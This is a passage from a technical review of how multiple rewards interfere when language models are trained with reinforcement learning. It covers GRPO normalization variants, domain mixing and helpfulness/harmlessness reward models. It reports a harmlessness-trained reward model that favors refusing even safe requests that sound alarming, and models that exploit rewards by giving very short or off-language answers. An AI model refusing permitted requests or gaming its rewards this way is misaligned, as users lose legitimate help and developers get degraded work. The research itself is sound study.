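### Saturation

A proxy that gives every response to a prompt the same score has no variance, and therefore no covariance with anything. Its influence fades gradually as its scores vary less. In Lu and Jiang's two-response example, every covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one response. The factor is 0.25 when the responses are equally likely, about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, and zero when only one remains.

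Strictly speaking, saturation is symmetric, because reweighting responses can't change the average of a proxy on which they all score the same. The effects are uneven because the saturated proxy stops supporting other proxies. Suppose training eliminates the bare guess from the four-response example and leaves the other three responses equally common. All three are clear, so the reward for clarity no longer has an effect. Correctness now has a variance of 0.222 and a covariance of −0.111 with shortness, so it falls if the weight on shortness exceeds 2. Before, the threshold was 3, because the only unclear response was also wrong and the reward for clarity had therefore been raising correctness.

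Some proxies saturate on far more prompts than others. Correctness has no variance on problems that the model always solves or never solves, but response length varies on both. If the model always solves 40% of the problems in a dataset, never solves another 40%, and solves the rest half the time, the variance of correctness averages only 0.05. On 80% of the problems, training rewards short responses and correctness does nothing to offset this. Under ideal reweighting this does no harm, since correctness can't change on those problems. In a real network, a habit of brevity learned on easy problems could carry over to harder ones.

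A small covariance is therefore ambiguous. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the covariance of accuracy with the total shrank once accuracy had leveled off, although nothing had gone wrong. Ceilings can also distort measurements of interference. In the same paper, the conciseness score on test problems starts at its maximum of 1.0 by design, so researchers can observe other objectives lowering it but not raising it.

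### Step size, order and starting point

Larger steps break the symmetry because gradients change as the model moves. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, analyze a model that trains on domain A, such as mathematics, and then on domain B. They write the damage to A in terms of its loss, a measure of error that training lowers:

increase in A's loss = (A's gradient) · (B's update) + ½ × (length of B's update)² × (A's curvature along B's update).

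Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. If A and B each take a small gradient step from the same model with the same step size η, the inner-product term is the same for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. The curvature term differs because the damage to A depends on A's curvature and the damage to B depends on B's. Suppose the gradients are perpendicular, both updates have length 0.1, and the curvatures are 8 for A and 2 for B. The inner-product term is then zero, but A's loss rises by 0.04 and B's by only 0.01. Halving the length of the updates would cut both increases to a quarter.

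The curvature term becomes more prominent when a model is trained on one domain after another. A's gradient is close to zero by the end of its stage, so the inner product is small, and B's stage may then move the model a long way. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score fell from 66.5 after its own stage to 57.7 at the end, while the question-answering score stayed at 62.3 through the last stage. In a separate joint run, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly perpendicular throughout, so the inner product did little to predict the drop. After the mathematics stage, the curvature of the mathematics loss was four to seven times as high along a selected part of the later update as along comparable random directions. But they tried only one order,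 so the mathematics score may have dropped more partly because two stages followed mathematics and only one followed question answering.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and science in both orders. Mathematics followed by science gave accuracies of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order was worse for both, at 77.8% and 25.4%. The effects of training on a single domain were also uneven. Training on science raised mathematics accuracy by 20.8 points, but training on mathematics raised science accuracy by only 9.0. Points on different tests may not be comparable, but the gap remains when each gain is divided by the gain from training on the tested domain itself. By that measure, transfer was 81% from science to mathematics and 33% from mathematics to science. The science figures need some caution because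 the model scored 19.6% after training on mathematics alone, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Part of the apparent transfer may come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

The order of individual updates can also matter. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model one update on mathematics and then one on chat. The alignment of the two gradients at a single point poorly predicted how much the chat update damaged mathematics, with a correlation of −0.19. The damage correlated more strongly, at 0.40, with how far the chat update restored tokens that the mathematics update had made less likely. However, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.69, and the updates changed only about 2.5% of the model's parameters.

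The starting model matters because it determines which responses training samples. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training samples eight responses to each. The responses to the easier problem almost always include both right and wrong answers. All eight responses to the harder problem are wrong 85% of the time, which makes every advantage zero. The easier problem therefore influences the harder one at nearly every update, while the harder one influences the easier one only about one time in seven.

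Nguyen and colleagues describe the outcome as winner-take-all. In their experiments, average accuracy rose during training, but after about 300 steps the model was less likely than the starting model to find at least one right answer in 256 attempts. Training also lowered the likelihood the model assigned to correct solutions the starting model had written. The experiments used a single reward for correctness, so problems can interfere with one another even without multiple proxies.

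### Asymmetric affinity between tasks

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network to perform several tasks, were measuring directional effects before the recent work on language models. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, take a trial gradient step on task i, changing only the parameters that the tasks share, and check what happens to the loss on task j. The affinity of i onto j is

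1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before the step).

A positive value means that the step on i helped j. Fifty and colleagues use a ratio because different tasks have losses on different scales, and they call the measure asymmetric. For a small step, however, the affinity is approximately η times the inner product of the gradients, divided by the loss on j, and only the divisor depends on the direction. If η times the inner product is 0.02 and the losses are 2.0 and 0.5, the affinities are 0.01 onto the first task and 0.04 onto the second, and they differ only because the losses do. Any asymmetry that remains after multiplying each affinity by its divisor must have another source, such as curvature.

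Affinity was nonetheless useful for deciding which tasks to train together. On a set of five computer-vision tasks, grouping by affinity cut the test loss by 10% compared with training on all five at once. But the affinities changed during training, and measuring them in only the first, middle or last quarter led to worse groupings. The best groupings also depended on the training settings. Fifty and colleagues trained every combination of nine tasks, each predicting one attribute of a face from a photograph. The groups that did best at twice the usual learning rate were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate at the usual rate than the best groups for that rate.

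Newer evidence from language models also calls for caution. In *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, Wu (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on one of seven subjects at a time and measured the change in accuracy on all seven, which gives 49 directed effects. Wu did this with two orderings of the training data, though the second set lacked one subject. After correction for multiple comparisons, no effect was statistically significant in both orderings. Wu then used the measured effects to decide which subjects should share a copy of the model. These groups scored 2.4 points below groups based on ordinary subject labels, and about the same as an allocation that used no information.

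One of the more consistent pairs in Wu's data was close to symmetric. In the first ordering, training on linear algebra turned a net 13 of 80 statistics problems from wrong to right, and training on statistics did the same for a net 14 of 80 linear algebra problems. With so few problems, though, even a ten-point difference between the two directions could have been due to chance.

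## What experiments on joint training have found

The examples so far don't show how often interference occurs. Lu and Jiang looked for it in language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using six datasets. They tested nine established ways of combining objectives, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the objectives' gradients, along with their own method, COVER. They count an objective as interfered with if it falls clearly from its own peak while another objective improves.

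All six datasets use a conciseness reward with the same moving cutoff as in the running example, but their other rewards differ. The last column gives starting, best and final scores under equal weights, except for IFEval.

| Dataset | Task | Rewards besides conciseness | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Accuracy, clarity | Accuracy 0.02, 0.50, 0.36 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Accuracy, clarity | Accuracy 0.08, 0.90, 0.85 |
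| MBPP | Short programs | Share passing all tests | Pass rate 0.57, 0.57, 0.42 |
| XSum | One-sentence summaries | Coverage, faithfulness | Coverage 0.24, 0.24, 0.05; faithfulness 0.16, 0.87, 0.79 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | Constraints met, helpfulness | Constraints met up 0.19, helpfulness down 0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Harmlessness 1.00 throughout; helpfulness 0.39, 0.72, 0.72 |

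### Which objectives lost

The main test ran ten methods on three models using MATH-500, and 19 of the 30 runs met the criterion for interference. Accuracy fell in all 19. Eighteen of them were on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum interfered. The evidence is limited because the runs cover one dataset and three models, with a single run for each combination of method and model. One of the 19 qualified only narrowly, since its method barely changed the model and accuracy fell by just 0.04.

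Unlike the base model, the instruction-tuned model usually ended up less accurate than it began. Its accuracy started at 0.48, and under nine of the ten methods it rose to between 0.53 and 0.58 before falling to between 0.38 and 0.46. Its responses shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

Lu and Jiang's main runs used an algorithm without clipping, and the pattern was the same when they repeated them with GRPO, which uses it. All but one of the interfering runs were again on the Qwen2.5 models. They report 21 interfering runs out of 30, although their counts for the three models add up to 20.

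Performance on code and summarization declined in a similar way. On MBPP, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and it never rose above its starting value. On XSum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces, and faithfulness measures how much of the model's wording appears in the reference. A four-token summary can score well on faithfulness while leaving out almost everything, so two of the three rewards favored very short summaries and together worked against coverage.

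Task difficulty seems to matter too. The GSM8K experiment used the same base model and three rewards as the MATH-500 experiment, but accuracy fell by only about 6% of its range after peaking. GSM8K's grade-school problems need few steps, so a short answer can still be right.

Rewards that look opposed do not always interfere. On IFEval, the helpfulness reward increases with word count up to 150 words, so it seems to conflict directly with conciseness. But when Lu and Jiang raised the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.55 and cut the weight on conciseness from 0.33 to 0.20, both scores rose, helpfulness from 0.72 to 0.99 and conciseness from 0.90 to 0.96. The share of constraints met fell from 0.69 to 0.61 as its weight dropped from 0.34 to 0.25.

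### Training on one reward at a time

Accuracy might have declined without any competing rewards, because reinforcement learning is often unstable late in a run. To separate the two causes, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone and on all three together. Each setting had three runs of 315 steps.

| Rewards used | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
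|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.594 | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.483 | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

When accuracy was the only reward, it fell 0.059 from its peak. In joint training it fell 0.141, so instability alone would explain only about two-fifths of the drop. Joint training also lowered the peak itself, which a criterion based on each objective's own peak does not measure. Final accuracy was 0.176 lower in joint training than in the accuracy-only runs, and the lower peak accounts for slightly more than half of that gap.

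The comparison does not show which of the added rewards caused the harm. Conciseness is probably the main cause, since joint training cut responses to 113 tokens while training on accuracy alone left them at 505. But clarity may also have contributed. When it was the only reward, accuracy rose to 0.483 and then fell to 0.134, even though responses did not get shorter. Runs that paired accuracy with just one other reward would help separate the effects.

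In the same runs, training on accuracy alone improved clarity 94% as much as training on clarity did, but training on clarity alone improved accuracy only 22% as much as training on accuracy did. The difference was smaller early in training, when the second figure was 81% between steps 20 and 40. This asymmetry looks like the one-way dependence described earlier, because a model that gets answers right usually shows steps and boxes a result, but a model can keep that format while no longer solving the problem.

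### Why the Qwen3 models mostly improved on everything

Accuracy also fell in most of the larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Base dropped from 0.67 to 0.51 under one method. Under the plain weighted sum, it dropped from 0.66 to an average of 0.30 over three runs, whose results varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.50 to 0.38, Ministral 8B from 0.74 to 0.51, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat from 0.23 to 0.19. Only Qwen3-8B-Base improved, from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500 and from 0.49 to 0.95 on a set of algebra problems.

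Because the covariance rule covers only a single step, Lu and Jiang also asked when training on the total score is certain to reach the highest possible total. They used the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a standard tool of optimization theory. If V is the average total score and V* is its maximum, the condition is

½ × (length of the gradient of V)² ≥ μ (V* − V)

for some positive number μ. The length of the gradient is the steepness of the slope that training climbs. The condition therefore rules out flat ground anywhere except at the top, and small uphill steps cannot get stuck partway. A larger μ means a steeper slope and faster progress.

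In the theorem's formula, μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high total score, and when the parameter changes favored by a response's individual tokens point in similar directions and do not cancel out. A model with a small μ could stall at responses that satisfy the easy rewards, such as short, tidy, wrong answers. If Qwen3 models have a larger μ, that would explain why they escaped.

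This is only a hypothesis about Qwen3. Lu and Jiang did not compute μ for any model, because some of its terms take too much computation for modern language models. They tried a training method based on an approximation, but it did not produce the gains they hoped for. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still reach the maximum. And it concerns only the total score, which can rise while the score on one objective falls.

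A short calculation reveals a more basic problem with the formula, which is

μ = [odds × s* × γ − 2Bσ_max] / 2B.

Here "odds" are the odds that the model gives the best response, s* is that response's total score, and B is the largest size a total can have. σ_max and σ_min describe how strongly the model's raw token scores react to parameter changes in the most and least sensitive directions. The theorem assumes that no token has a probability above 1 − ε until the model is optimal. A response of L tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, so its odds are at most 1/(εL). Since γ is at most about ε√L × σ_min, the positive term is at most about Bσ_min/√L, which is always smaller than the 2Bσ_max that is subtracted. So μ is negative for every model that meets the assumptions, and the inequality holds for any function when μ is negative. The theorem therefore does not show that the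 three ingredients matter, though they may.

The experiments provide little support for the first ingredient. Ministral 8B started with much higher accuracy than Qwen3-8B-Base and still declined. But starting accuracy is only a rough guide, because it also includes correct answers that are long or messy.

Response length tracks the losses more closely. The four larger models outside the Qwen3 family all ended at about 100 tokens per response, while Qwen3-8B-Base went from about 1,900 to 650. In the one Qwen3-1.7B-Base run that showed interference, responses shrank to about 210 tokens. Why the Qwen3 models usually stop shortening their answers early enough to avoid the losses remains unexplained.

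### Mixing domains instead of rewards

Joint training appears far less harmful in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares one model trained on five domains at once with five specialists. The domains are mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model calls software tools. Every model started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base and trained with GRPO. Each specialist trained for 400 steps, while the mixed model trained for 1,000 steps of the same size, or about 200 per domain on average.

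Unlike in Lu and Jiang's set-up, each response receives only the reward of its own domain, so a mathematics answer gets no reward for brevity or for following formatting rules. One domain can therefore help or harm another only through the parameters they share.

| Benchmark | Domain | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
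| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Coding | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Coding | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Science | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | Instruction following | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | Agent tasks | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

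The mixed model beat the specialist on six of the nine benchmarks, despite having less training in each domain. It scored about two points lower on both coding tests and tied on GPQA-Diamond. Merging the specialists into one model gave nearly the same average, 61.6 against 61.2, but the mixed run needed 58% of the computing time.

Training a specialist in one domain affected its scores in other domains unevenly. Agent training produced 77% and 33% of coding training's gains on the two coding tests, but coding training produced only 6% of agent training's gain on the agent test. Mathematics training raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, more than science training did, while science training produced 26% to 40% of mathematics training's gains in mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, found more transfer from science to mathematics than the reverse.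 The direction of the larger transfer can evidently depend on the earlier fine-tuning, the training data or the tests.

An average can also hide losses on particular problems. *To Mix or To Merge* compares the mixed model with the mathematics specialist on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each. The text reports 16 gains, 11 losses and 3 ties, but the printed per-problem figures show 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because one attempt in 64 would change the second decimal place.

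On either count, the result depends on a few problems. The success rate rose by 41, 49 and 50 percentage points on three problems, and without those three the mixed model would have been slightly behind the specialist. Two of the losses exceeded 20 points, too much to put down to chance, but many of the smaller changes could be noise. The mixed model solved a somewhat different set of problems than the specialist, and it did better overall despite interference on some problems.

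The mixed model had a larger loss in an ability that none of the rewards measured. Each model judged whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning and between 77.0 and 91.1 for the specialists, but only 58.1 for the mixed model, which scored 27.5 on IFEval. Since about 93% of the mixed model's IFEval answers were right, a judge that approved everything would have scored far higher. The model must have rejected most of its own sound reasoning or failed to give a readable verdict, which the test also counts as a rejection. Mixing may not be the cause, however, because the mixed model also trained for two and a half times as many steps as any specialist.

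### Helpfulness and harmlessness inside one reward model

Most of the rewards in these experiments come from rules or tests. When a reward model is used instead, interference can begin earlier, while that model is still learning what people prefer. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 161,000 human comparisons between responses. One part of the dataset concerns helpfulness and the other harmlessness, which often means refusing a dangerous request. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each combination three times, producing 54 reward models.

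For all six starting points, the mixed reward model agreed with human raters less often on held-out comparisons than either specialist did on its own part of the data. In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall against the weaker specialist shrank from 5.9 points at 135 million parameters to 3.7 at 360 million and 0.6 at 1.7 billion. This suggests that limited capacity causes some of the interference. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, with shortfalls of 4.3, 3.1 and 4.4 points from smallest to largest.

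Tanwar and Atanasova also tested the reward models on three public benchmarks, which they divided into 8 harmlessness tasks and 17 helpfulness tasks. The first and last columns below are averages over those tasks, and the middle two are individual harmlessness tasks.

| Trained on | Harmlessness tasks | Prefers refusing dangerous requests | Prefers answering safe requests that sound alarming | Helpfulness tasks |
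|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.8% | 95.8% | 5.8% | 43.9% |
| Helpfulness | 30.5% | 0.2% | 91.4% | 51.3% |
| Both | 60.6% | 41.6% | 63.9% | 50.3% |

The jointly trained model scored 10 points below the harmlessness specialist on harmlessness tasks, but only 1 point below the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness tasks. If the training data contained more comparisons about helpfulness, that could explain part of the difference.

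A mixed model that differs from a specialist is not always worse. The harmlessness specialist favored refusing almost regardless of the request, so it did very badly when answering was the right response. Compared with that specialist, the mixed model was 54 points worse at refusing dangerous requests and 58 points better at accepting safe ones. Whether the mixed model is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

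A similar caution applies to retention, the share of test items that the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. When a task offers two responses and the specialists disagree, one of them must be right, so the measure compares the mixed model with always choosing the correct specialist.

To find where the objectives interact inside the network, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons (the individual units in its layers) by their average activation on each objective's data, then switched off the top 10%. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness specialist lowered its score by about 13 points on harmlessness tasks and raised it by 1 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness specialist lowered its score by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised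 it by 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and often suppresses the other. By these figures, the helpfulness neurons suppress harmlessness more than the harmlessness neurons suppress helpfulness.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that damage to any reward model should push its choices toward guessing, which raises its score on tasks where it had been doing worse than chance. After the neurons were switched off, the helpfulness specialist's preference for refusing dangerous requests rose from 0.2% to 14%, while its preference for answering safe requests fell from 91% to 70%. Both specialists moved toward 50% on all five harmlessness tasks with two options. The reward scores also bunched up around zero, as they would if the signal were weaker.

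The evidence about shared neurons is less open to this objection. The two specialists' top groups of neurons overlapped by about half, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered either score by at most 1.2 points.

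Tanwar and Atanasova then replaced the shared neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from one specialist or the other. If the neurons did the same job for both objectives, the two replacements should have changed accuracy in the same direction. The score for this agreement ranges from −1 (never the same direction) to +1 (always the same direction). On harmlessness tasks it was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The two objectives appear to use some of the same neurons in incompatible ways, but the effect is clear only on harmlessness tasks.

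Sharing parts of a network is not harmful in itself. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training also changed many of the same weights in different specialists. For any two specialists, 45% to 48% of the weights changed in either were changed in both, compared with the 18% expected by chance. But the changes to these shared weights tended to be in similar directions, and the domains mostly helped one another.

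### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree partly because they count losses against different baselines.

| Study | What the model learns jointly | Baseline for a loss | Largest reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Jiang | Two or three rewards for every response | The objective's own peak | Mathematics accuracy, program pass rate, summary coverage |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Five domains, one reward per response | A specialist model | About 2 points in coding; 25 points in judging its own reasoning, against the starting model |
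| Tanwar and Atanasova | Two kinds of human preference, one score | A specialist reward model | About 10 points on harmlessness tasks |

Whether a joint run counts as a success can depend on the baseline. Lu and Jiang's joint runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base ended with higher accuracy than the starting model, which matters to someone deciding whether to train at all. They also ended with lower accuracy than the accuracy-only runs, which matters to someone deciding whether to add the other rewards. The drop from peak accuracy is mainly useful for choosing when to stop training. The programming and summarization scores ended below where they began, so those losses are harder to dispute.

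The objectives differ as well. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, every response earns reward for being short, and the skills that declined most need longer responses. In HH-RLHF, the two kinds of preference can favor opposite responses to similar requests. The five domains share no prompts, and skills such as careful reasoning are useful in several of them.

Comparing the objectives would be more informative if the models were the same. The mild results for mixed domains come from a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3 models also mostly avoided interference in Lu and Jiang's experiments. Adding a conciseness reward to the five-domain mixture, or training a Qwen2.5 model on the same mixture without that reward, would help show how much of the difference comes from the rewards and how much from the model.

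## Why the weights as written differ from the weights in effect

A written weight sets how much one point of a proxy counts relative to one point of another. Training then converts the total score into advantages, and GRPO and most of its variants divide by a standard deviation in this step. A proxy's effective weight is its influence on the update after this step. Because the standard deviation depends on which responses the model wrote, the same written weight can produce an effective weight ten times as large on one prompt as on another.

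### What GRPO divides by

GRPO divides the basic advantage, s − s̄, by σₛ, the standard deviation of the total scores in the group. Since the total is a sum, its variance contains every pair of proxies:

σₛ² = sum over all pairs j, k of wⱼwₖCov(rⱼ, rₖ).

This includes each proxy paired with itself. In the four-response example with equal weights, the three variances add up to 0.625. The covariances, each counted twice, subtract 0.125, leaving the variance of 0.50 in the table.

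Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the balance among proxies within a prompt, because every response to that prompt has the same denominator. But it changes how much each prompt counts relative to others, which is enough to cancel the effect of a small weight. Suppose shortness has a weight of 0.1 and correctness a weight of 1. On a hard problem, all eight responses are wrong and four of them are short. The totals are 0.1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Giving shortness a weight of 1 would have produced the same advantages. On an easier problem, half the responses are right and half are short, independently of each other. The standard deviation is then about 0.50, so a short response's advantage is only about 0.2 higher than that of an equally correct long one, compared with 2 on the hard problem.

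Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, conclude from this cancellation that no fixed weight is safe for a dataset that contains hard prompts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives a similar result for AI agents that earn a small bonus for predictions while they work. In a group of failed attempts, returns differ only because of a penalty and the bonus, which is multiplied by a coefficient λ. If the bonus accounts for nearly all the spread in returns, λ cancels out of the advantages. If the penalty accounts for nearly all of it, the bonus has almost no effect, so λ hardly matters. Changing λ has a gradual effect only when the bonus and the penalty contribute similar amounts of spread.

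The cancellation can also be useful. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward partly because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong. A second reward that still varies within the group provides a signal, but on those prompts it acts at full strength regardless of its coefficient.

Negative covariance causes a different problem, because opposed rewards can shrink the shared denominator toward zero and so magnify noise (*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026). If half the responses are right and long, with a total reward of 1.00, and half are wrong and short, with a total of 0.99, the advantages are still +1 and −1. A difference of 0.01 in the total produces a full-sized update, and a slightly higher weight on shortness would reverse its direction.

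### Different outcomes with the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another effect of the division, using an example with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, so the advantages are ±0.71 instead of the ±1 that the earlier convention would give.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | Without dividing | Each reward normalized first |
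|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.00 | ±1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 |
| 1 and 1, from different rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of two where one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Liu and colleagues argue that earning both should give a larger advantage, and that losing this distinction makes training less accurate. Normalizing each reward separately restores the distinction, as does leaving out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In larger groups, however, leaving out the division adds few distinct advantage values, while normalizing separately adds many.

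Having more distinct values does not necessarily make them better, and some of the lost information is not recovered. With two equally weighted rewards, if every response earns exactly one of them, each response's two normalized scores are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong, in this case, to state that three responses with totals of 1, 1 and 1 can get nonzero advantages if they earned different rewards.

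*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards for the precision, coverage and writing quality of image captions. It proves that, with the competing responses held fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on the total of its rewards, so responses with equal totals tie. This happens because GRPO adds the rewards, not because it divides by the spread. Normalizing each reward first still ends in a sum, so it also produces ties, but between different pairs of responses.

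### Normalizing each reward before adding

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) computes a separate advantage for every reward and then adds them with the developer's weights:

A = w₁(r₁ − r̄₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − r̄ₙ)/σₙ.

It then subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding rewards doesn't inflate the update. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had proposed earlier, uses the same sum with all weights equal to 1 and no batch normalization.

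Within one prompt, both methods are equivalent to a weighted sum that gives proxy k the weight wₖ/σₖ instead of wₖ, so the scale of a reward doesn't matter. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks responses. A weight applied before normalization therefore cancels, so developers who want weights need to apply them afterward.

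The new weights favor whichever proxy varies least, which isn't always what the developer would choose. Here are the four responses to the mathematics problem again, with equal written weights:

| Response | Basic advantage | From correctness | From shortness | From clarity | Sum after normalizing each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, right | 0 | +1.00 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.15 |
| B: brief, right | +1 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +2.15 |
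| C: bare guess, wrong | −1 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −2.15 |
| D: brief, wrong | 0 | −1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.15 |

The plain total gave A and D the same score. Normalizing each reward separates them but ranks the wrong answer higher. Only one of the four responses is long, while two are wrong, so the penalty is 1.73 for being long and 1 for being wrong.

Normalization also doesn't make all proxies rise equally. Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Under MO-GRPO, this correlation is 1/√K for each of K uncorrelated rewards. In the four-response example, where the rewards are correlated, it is 0.65 for correctness, 0.06 for shortness and 0.81 for clarity, compared with 0.71, 0 and 0.82 under GRPO. Shortness barely gains because the other proxies still conflict with it.

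MO-GRPO helps when rewards differ greatly in spread. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its quality score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. With MO-GRPO, the same base model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for quality. A separate language model preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the starting model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the GRPO translations.

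Their other test is less informative about conflict because its three rewards favored the same actions on average. There were 50 actions, and the rewards' random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or failed on the less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. This mainly shows that normalizing keeps a noisy reward from dominating a precise one.

No fixed set of weights can reproduce the effect of normalizing each reward, which makes the weights differ from prompt to prompt and change as the spreads change. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) compared the two approaches on an image generator with rewards for legible text, correct colors and general appeal. Raising the weight on appeal from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 improved appeal but lowered the other two scores, while normalizing each reward gave a better balance. The sweep varied only one weight, so it doesn't rule out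 a good fixed combination.

### The tool-calling test

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must pick a software function and fill in its arguments. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured how well the call matched the reference. The other was 1 if the output followed the required format and 0 otherwise. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps with four responses per question. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are averages over five runs:

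| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

Removing the division by the standard deviation left accuracy almost unchanged but eliminated correct formatting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Division doesn't affect the balance between rewards within a prompt, so that balance can't be the direct cause, but the balance between prompts may be. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, which enlarges the update where rewards vary little. When a prompt's four responses differ only in format, GRPO gives that prompt the same overall influence as one where the scores for the calls differ by several points.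 Without the division, the correctness reward would dominate the batch because its range is six times that of the format reward. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Rescaling the whole update for a prompt

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues propose, leaves the centered total as it is and changes only the denominator. It replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

advantage = (s − s̄) / √(sum over all pairs j, k of the correlation of rⱼ and rₖ).

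Each proxy that varies contributes 1 for its pairing with itself, and proxies that don't vary contribute nothing.

In an example with two small, nearly duplicate rewards and a large one that supplies 91% of the total's variance, GRPO's denominator is about 3.94 and CorrGRPO's is about 2.32, so CorrGRPO makes all advantages for the prompt 1.7 times as large. CorrGRPO's denominator, unlike GRPO's, is affected more by the correlation between the two small rewards than by their weak correlations with the large one.

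But under CorrGRPO, the rewards' contributions all grow by the same factor. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward part of a prompt's update changes only in length, not in direction. The large reward still contributes nine times as much to the advantages as each small one, whereas GDPO would make the three contributions equal. CorrGRPO therefore doesn't stop one reward from outweighing the others on the same prompt.

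The table compares the effective weights, leaving out GDPO's batch step, which rescales all proxies alike.

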